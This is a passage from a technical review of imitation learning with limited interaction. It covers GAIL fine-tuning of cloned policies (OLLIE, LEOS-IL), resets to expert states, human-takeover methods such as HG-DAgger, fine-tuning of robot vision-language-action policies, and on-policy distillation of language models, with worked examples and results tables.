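Offline scores can reduce the number of candidates to test. In simulation, the best of 12 checkpoints was RACE's first choice only 44% of the time, but it was among the top five 95% of the time. Testing only those five would save more than half the trials. Kim and colleagues also describe statistical procedures that stop a comparison once the evidence is strong enough, and others that combine real trials with simulated ones from matching starting positions. If the outcomes of these paired trials have a correlation of 0.7,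 and the number of simulated trials is almost unlimited, the combined estimate needs only about half as many real trials for the same precision.

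## What does a little interaction after offline training buy?

A learner can first clone the expert from offline data and then act in the environment for a short time. Cloning avoids the clumsiest and most dangerous attempts that a learner would make from scratch, and the interaction adds data from the states its own errors lead to.

In adversarial imitation, interaction after offline training often makes the cloned policy worse. Sun and colleagues, who started GAIL from a cloned policy, suspected that the policy had overfitted to the demonstrations. Yue, Hua and colleagues (2024), in *OLLIE*, found a different cause in the discriminator.

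### How a cloned start gets lost

GAIL begins with an untrained discriminator, whose outputs are arbitrary. Suppose a cloned kart policy steers correctly through a bend, but the new discriminator outputs 0.4 for the correct action and 0.6 for a wrong one. With the reward −log(1 − D), the correct action receives 0.51 and the wrong one 0.92, so the first updates push the policy towards the wrong action. By the time the discriminator becomes accurate, the policy may have lost much of what it learned from cloning, a risk that doesn't arise when the policy starts from a random network.

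Yue and colleagues used GAIL to fine-tune policies that three offline methods, DWBC, ISWBC and MLIRL, had trained with supplementary data. All of the policies got worse at first. They then ran each initial policy for more than 100 episodes and trained the discriminator on the resulting data before updating the policy. This prevented the decline, a result that overfitting alone would not explain. But 100 episodes of up to 1,000 steps is a lot of interaction for a method that is supposed to need little.

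Another remedy is to penalise the learner for moving away from the cloned policy. *Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ren, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) reports that this has worked on a variety of problems but can make the learner average between different ways of doing a task. For example, if half the demonstrations pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the averaged path hits the obstacle.

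### OLLIE: a discriminator that fits the policy

OLLIE computes a matching discriminator from quantities that offline training has already produced. Its offline stage resembles DemoDICE without the extra term that keeps the learner near the recorded data (α = 0):

1. Train a classifier d(s,a) to distinguish the demonstrations from the full dataset.
2. Find a weight y(s,a) for each recorded pair, which estimates how many times as often the best policy would produce the pair as the dataset does.
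3. Train the policy by BC on all the data, multiplying each pair's loss by y.
4. Compute the starting discriminator from d and y, and continue with ordinary GAIL.

Step 4 takes only a line of algebra. The best discriminator for a policy is ρ_E/(ρ_E + ρ_π). The classifier supplies the ratio ρ_E/ρ_U = d/(1 − d), where ρ_U is the distribution of the full dataset, and the weight supplies ρ_π/ρ_U = y. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by ρ_U gives

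D(s,a) = [d/(1 − d)] / [d/(1 − d) + y]

If d is 0.8, the expert produces the pair four times as often as the dataset does. A policy with y = 4 produces it as often as the expert, so D is 0.5 and the reward is 0.69. At y = 2 the policy produces it too rarely, and the reward rises to 1.10. At y = 8 the reward falls to 0.41. So even without rollouts, the first rewards push the policy in the right direction. But the formula describes the ideal solution of step 2, and the network trained in step 3 may behave differently in states the data don't cover.

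Step 2 also removes a bias. DemoDICE's objective contains the exponential of an average over next states, but the data usually contain only one next state for each pair. Suppose the advantage δ = r + γν(s′) − ν(s) is 0 or 2 with equal probability. The quantity OLLIE needs is exp(1 − 1) = 1, but averaging exp(δ − 1) over single transitions gives 1.54. Yue and colleagues use the identity

exp(δ − 1) = max over y of { δy − y log y }

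Because δ is no longer inside an exponential, single transitions give an unbiased estimate. The maximising y is the weight itself. Removing the bias matters only if transitions are random, so it can explain little of OLLIE's success on the nearly deterministic MuJoCo tasks.

The table shows scores before and after ten episodes of fine-tuning, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the expert 100. The learner had 1,000 low-quality recordings and one demonstration (ten for the pen task). CSIL learns a reward along with its cloned policy.

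| Task | DWBC | ISWBC | CSIL | OLLIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, walking | 23 → 13 | 26 → 16 | 0 → 42 | 55 → 83 |
| HalfCheetah | 0 → 2 | 12 → 7 | 15 → 40 | 33 → 47 |
| Hopper | 76 → 44 | 67 → 39 | 16 → 69 | 80 → 90 |
| Walker | 57 → 31 | 47 → 35 | 8 → 20 | 64 → 64 |
| Robot hand turning a pen | 38 → 23 | 47 → 25 | 34 → 41 | 64 → 72 |
| Ant in a large maze | 0 → 0 | 4 → 3 | 0 → 6 | 35 → 61 |

DWBC and ISWBC lost up to half of their scores when GAIL fine-tuned them with a new discriminator. CSIL's reward also comes from the same offline training as its policy, and CSIL improved on all six tasks, which supports the explanation.

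Ten episodes on the locomotion tasks are at most 10,000 steps, a fifth of what Ho and Ermon's GAIL used for a single iteration. That wasn't enough for OLLIE to reach the expert's level from one demonstration. With five, it scored between 97 and 112 on the four locomotion tasks, though it had already scored 103 on Ant before any interaction. OLLIE also worked on two image-based robot-arm tasks where GAIL trained from scratch failed. Yue and colleagues note that GAIL is still on-policy, so an off-policy version might need even fewer steps.

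### Demonstrators of mixed quality

OLLIE requires labels showing which recordings come from the expert. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, drop this requirement. Their method, LEOS-IL, requires only labels showing who made each recording, and assumes that the demonstrators differ in skill.

Its offline stage learns to score individual steps by guessing which demonstrator they came from. Suppose two demonstrators contributed equally, and 90% of one's steps are good but only 10% of the other's. A step that is certainly good came from the better demonstrator with a probability of 0.9, and a step that is certainly bad with a probability of 0.1. If f is the probability that a step is good, the probability that it came from the better demonstrator is

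q = 0.1 + 0.8f

A classifier output of q = 0.74 therefore implies f = 0.8. Nobody knows the 90% and 10% in advance, so LEOS-IL starts from random guesses. It trains the scoring model, calculates the share of each demonstrator's steps that score above 0.5, uses these shares as the new guesses, and repeats. The procedure can end up with good and bad swapped, because the swapped labels fit the data equally well. An expert checks five steps to rule this out, though checking only one worked about as well.

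In the online stage, the learner starts as a novice and earns a reward of −log(1 − f). The scoring model keeps training, using the learner's steps as bad examples and the fraction k of recorded steps that it scores highest as good ones.

In the harder of two tests, only 5% to 15% of each demonstrator's steps came from a good policy. On Ant, LEOS-IL scored 5,932, compared with 1,440 for GAIL trained on all the recordings and 5,542 for GAIL given only the good steps. On HalfCheetah, LEOS-IL scored 7,335, compared with 3,163 for GAIL trained on all the recordings and 9,194 for GAIL given only the good steps. All three HalfCheetah scores were far below the 15,948 of the policy that supplied the good steps.

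The online stage also made the scoring of the old recordings more accurate. Of the Ant steps that the model labelled good, 52% really were good after the offline stage, compared with 98% after the online stage. When Pan and colleagues switched off this relabelling, the Ant score fell to 3,316.

The online stage used a lot of interaction, though. It ran for 200 rounds of 15,000 steps, or 3 million steps in total, which would take about a week of continuous driving at five steering commands a second. Pan and colleagues also set k to the true share of good steps, which a user with unlabelled data wouldn't know. Halving k from 0.1 did little harm, but doubling it to 0.2 reduced the Ant score to 1,757, so a low guess is safer.

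### Starting from the expert's states

In adversarial imitation, the learner uses much of its interaction just to find good states. Suppose a task has 20 steps with two possible actions each, and the learned reward comes only after one exact sequence of actions. A learner that tries sequences at random finds the right one about once in a million attempts. If it can start from the expert's second-to-last state, it needs only a few attempts to learn the last action. It can then start one step earlier, and so on back to the beginning.

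*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2023) proves that the number of steps standard inverse RL methods need grows exponentially with the horizon in the worst case, and that resets to demonstrated states make that growth polynomial. Rollouts also let the learner compensate for its own errors, which BC can't do. Suppose the expert keeps to the middle of the road, but the learner sometimes drifts right later on and goes off the edge. BC still copies the expert's middle line, while a learner that sees where its own steering takes it can move left before the drift begins.

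Resets also have a drawback. A learner that improves its choices only in the expert's states may handle other states badly, so its loss can again grow with the square of the horizon. Swamy and colleagues' practical method, FILTER, therefore mixes the two kinds of start. On locomotion tasks, starting half of the episodes from demonstrated states worked better than starting all of them there, but in a large maze, starting all of them there worked best. FILTER learned faster than a strong version of GAIL on four of five simulated tasks.

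The method requires an environment that can put the learner into any state. Most simulators can do this. On a real track, a person can carry a kart to the middle of a bend but can't give it the speed and direction it had when the expert drove through.

### Reusing the expert's steps instead

Ren and colleagues get a similar benefit without resets by training the critic and the policy on a mixture of the learner's steps and the expert's. This resembles SQIL, but the rewards come from a discriminator. The learner can find the reward from the expert's steps, so it has less to explore.

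Their theory explains why a learner can ignore most of the environment. A discriminator rates the expert above the learner, but some third behaviour may score higher still. Looking for it is wasted effort if the aim is only to match the expert. Ren and colleagues prove that

J(expert) − J(π̄) ≤ R_π/T + H · R_f/T

where J is the return under the true reward and π̄ is a mixture of the policies from T rounds. R_π is a bound on the total by which these policies fall short of the expert under the rewards chosen along the way, and R_f measures how far those rewards were from the most revealing choice. The learner has to keep up with the expert on average, and never has to find the best policy for any of the rewards.

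The model-free version of this idea, HyPE, has no special requirements for the environment. The second version, HyPER, also learns a model of the environment from both kinds of data and resets the learner to the expert's states inside that model. It therefore takes steps in the real environment only to see how the current policy behaves, but it depends on an accurate model.

On simulated locomotion tasks with 64 demonstrations and occasional random actions, both methods reached the expert's level faster than FILTER, BC and a GAIL-like baseline. HyPER ran for 150,000 steps, and the model-free methods ran for a million. IQ-Learn did worse than BC on some of these tasks, perhaps because the random actions made values harder to learn.

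On a harder task, a large maze, all the earlier interactive methods, including FILTER, scored zero. (Ren and colleagues explain that FILTER's earlier success in mazes also relied on training with the expert's steps.) HyPE learned something but overtook BC, which took no environment steps, only with real resets. HyPER overtook BC without real resets, and reached BC's level with roughly a tenth of the interaction that HyPE with resets needed.

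### Letting a human take over

A person can also bring the learner back to good states. In HG-DAgger, which Kelly and colleagues tested on a real car, the learner drives while the expert watches. When the expert sees the car enter an unsafe region, they take over, steer it back to a safe and stable state, and hand back control. The learner trains on the expert's actions during these takeovers, which demonstrate the recoveries that BC lacks. Kelly and colleagues expect these labels to be better than those in plain DAgger because the expert has uninterrupted control.

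The environment needs no special features, but the expert's job is demanding. If the learner needs help 5% of the time, the expert has to watch for 20 hours to produce one hour of corrections. They also have to react quickly. A car at 50 kilometres an hour travels about 14 metres in one second, so the method protects the car only if trouble develops slowly enough for the expert to react in time.

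Some later methods let the robot decide when to ask for help. *ThriftyDAgger* (2021) bases this decision on how novel and risky a situation is, within a limit on the human's effort. The person no longer has to watch constantly, but the robot must recognise when it needs help. *Physical AI* notes that such methods depend on accurate estimates of novelty and risk, because thresholds on these estimates control how often the human intervenes. The robot keeps interrupting if the threshold is too low and can carry on into an accident if it is too high. Kelly and colleagues found far more collisions where disagreement between networks was high, so disagreement offers some warning.

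### Large robot policies

Several robot policies from 2025 and 2026 first learn by cloning demonstrations, then improve using corrections or the robot's own attempts. They are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction in words into movements.

For *π∗0.6* (2025), the developers collected 300 attempts at folding T-shirts on four robots in each of two rounds, with no human corrections. For assembling boxes, each round had 600 autonomous attempts and 360 in which a remote operator intervened. At two minutes per attempt, each round of box assembly would take 32 hours of robot time. The final policy succeeded more than 90% of the time on every task except folding varied laundry. With T-shirts and shorts, the cloned policy's success rate was already close to the maximum, and further training mainly made it faster.

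Other developers report larger changes in success rates on real robots, each averaged over four tasks:

| Source and policy | Added after cloning | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CARE* (2026), π0 | Corrective recordings | 30.8% | 50.0% |
| *CARE*, π0-FAST | Corrective recordings | 18.8% | 31.3% |
| *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026) | Reinforcement learning with feedback from a world model | 43.4% | 75.1% |

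The CARE tests used 100 trials per task, so the gains are unlikely to be due to chance. An earlier recovery method, FailSafe, raised the success rate of π0 only to 36.3%, so the choice of corrections matters. The gains in *Achieve What You Imagined* were very uneven. Success on a task with a cup rose from 33.3% to 83.3%, while a task with a toy duck started at 95% and had little room to improve.

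Some of these methods go beyond imitation because they use a reward. For *π∗0.6*, people labelled which attempts had succeeded. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes 96 robots that pool their attempts, each labelled as a success or failure, and improve without further demonstrations or corrections. The robots may run different versions of the policy, so the shared data is off-policy. Giving an outcome label takes less skill than making a corrective movement, but the label doesn't include what the robot should have done.

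Interaction after cloning can make a policy worse even when the reward is correct. *Task-Space Imitation Guidance for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* compares several ways to improve a cloned policy in simulation. On a tool-hanging task, the cloned policy succeeded 50% of the time. The success rate fell to 25% after training with ResFiT, which learns corrections to the cloned policy's actions, and to 0% with a method that adjusts the cloned policy's random inputs.

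The paper's own method, TIGER, finished at 79%. It trains a separate policy and uses the cloned one as a guide. Every few steps, the cloned policy predicts where the gripper should go next. The new policy earns a small reward for moving the gripper closer to that point and a larger one for completing the task. On a shape-sorting task, TIGER raised success from 10% to 93%. The cloned policy had failed mostly at the final insertion, so its guidance before that step was still useful.

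These gains took far more than ten episodes. TIGER reached 90% on shape sorting after 205,000 steps. On the tool task, it needed 330,000 steps to reach 50%, which the cloned policy had achieved without any interaction.

### Language models: interaction without danger

For a language model, the state is the prompt and the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of one), and the environment appends that token to the text. Interaction means generating text, which doesn't wear out hardware and can't hurt anyone as long as no person or program acts on the text. Resets are easy too, because any beginning of a text can serve as the starting state. The only reason to avoid interaction is the computation it takes.

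Distillation trains a student model to imitate a teacher, which is usually larger. In the offline version, the teacher writes answers y to prompts x and the student minimises

L_offline = −E_teacher[Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁)]

This is BC's loss. *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability* (2026) derives it from the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the teacher's and the student's next-token probabilities, by replacing the teacher's probabilities with the one token the teacher wrote. That saves computing a probability for every token in the vocabulary at every position. Offline distillation also has BC's weakness. *Self-Policy Distillation via Capability-Selective Subspace Projection* (2026) points out that the student is trained to continue text another model wrote, but in use it has to continue its own.

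In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answer and the teacher scores it token by token. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the standard objective, which the student minimises:

L_on-policy = E_student[Σₜ KL(π(·|x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) ‖ π_T(·|x, y₁…yₜ₋₁))]

where π_T is the teacher. For a single token, log π(yₜ) − log π_T(yₜ) gives an unbiased estimate of the divergence. If the student wrote a token to which it gave a probability of 0.5 and the teacher 0.01, this estimate is 3.9. The student thus gets a score for every token, whereas a reward for the final answer gives it one score for the whole text. A cheaper variant than the full objective compares the two models only on the tokens that the student considers most likely.

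The two objectives also measure the divergence in opposite directions. Suppose the teacher gives three possible next tokens probabilities of 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01, and neither of two students can match this exactly:

| Student's probabilities | KL(teacher ‖ student) | KL(student ‖ teacher) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.78 |
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 1.13 | 0.44 |

The first student covers both of the teacher's good options but picks the bad token 30% of the time, and it scores better under the offline direction. The second settles on one good option and scores better under the on-policy direction. Comparing the two methods can therefore confuse the effect of the direction with that of who wrote the text. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) separates the two effects by training students with each source of text and each direction.

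On-policy distillation takes more computation because the student has to keep generating new text throughout training. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Effective On-policy Distillation from Reasoning Prefixes*, found that the useful training signal is often concentrated near the beginning of an answer. They cut the student's answers short and trained it only on these beginnings. On mathematics and other benchmarks, this matched full on-policy distillation with 2 to 47 times less training computation. A short beginning written by the teacher also made the student much more likely to reach the right answer, which suggests that many failures start with a poor first approach.

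Storing the student's text saves even more generation. *Rethinking Offline On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a version in four stages:

1. Fine-tune the student on the teacher's text.
2. Let this student write a fixed set of answers.
3. Have the same teacher score every token in them.
4. Train the student on the stored answers and scores, without generating anything new.

The experiments use a 4-billion-parameter student and keep every completed answer, right or wrong. Despite its name, the method is on-policy only at the start of stage 4. After the first update, the stored answers come from an earlier version of the student, as in a replay buffer.

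Importance weights are easier to compute here than for a robot. The environment adds no uncertainty, so the weight for an answer is the product of the ratios of the student's new to old token probabilities. But over a long answer this product can become very large or very small, as in off-policy evaluation.

In practice, stale text seems to do less damage than this suggests. *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) reports that training on stored student text is often better than sampling new text throughout, and recommends choosing between them based on how much the student and teacher overlap at the start. Much of the benefit of interaction may therefore come from training on the kinds of mistakes the student makes, which a single round of generation can supply. A student much smaller than its teacher could be an exception, since Viano and colleagues found that repeated queries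 help most when the learner can't represent the expert's policy. However, their method learns values instead of matching token probabilities.
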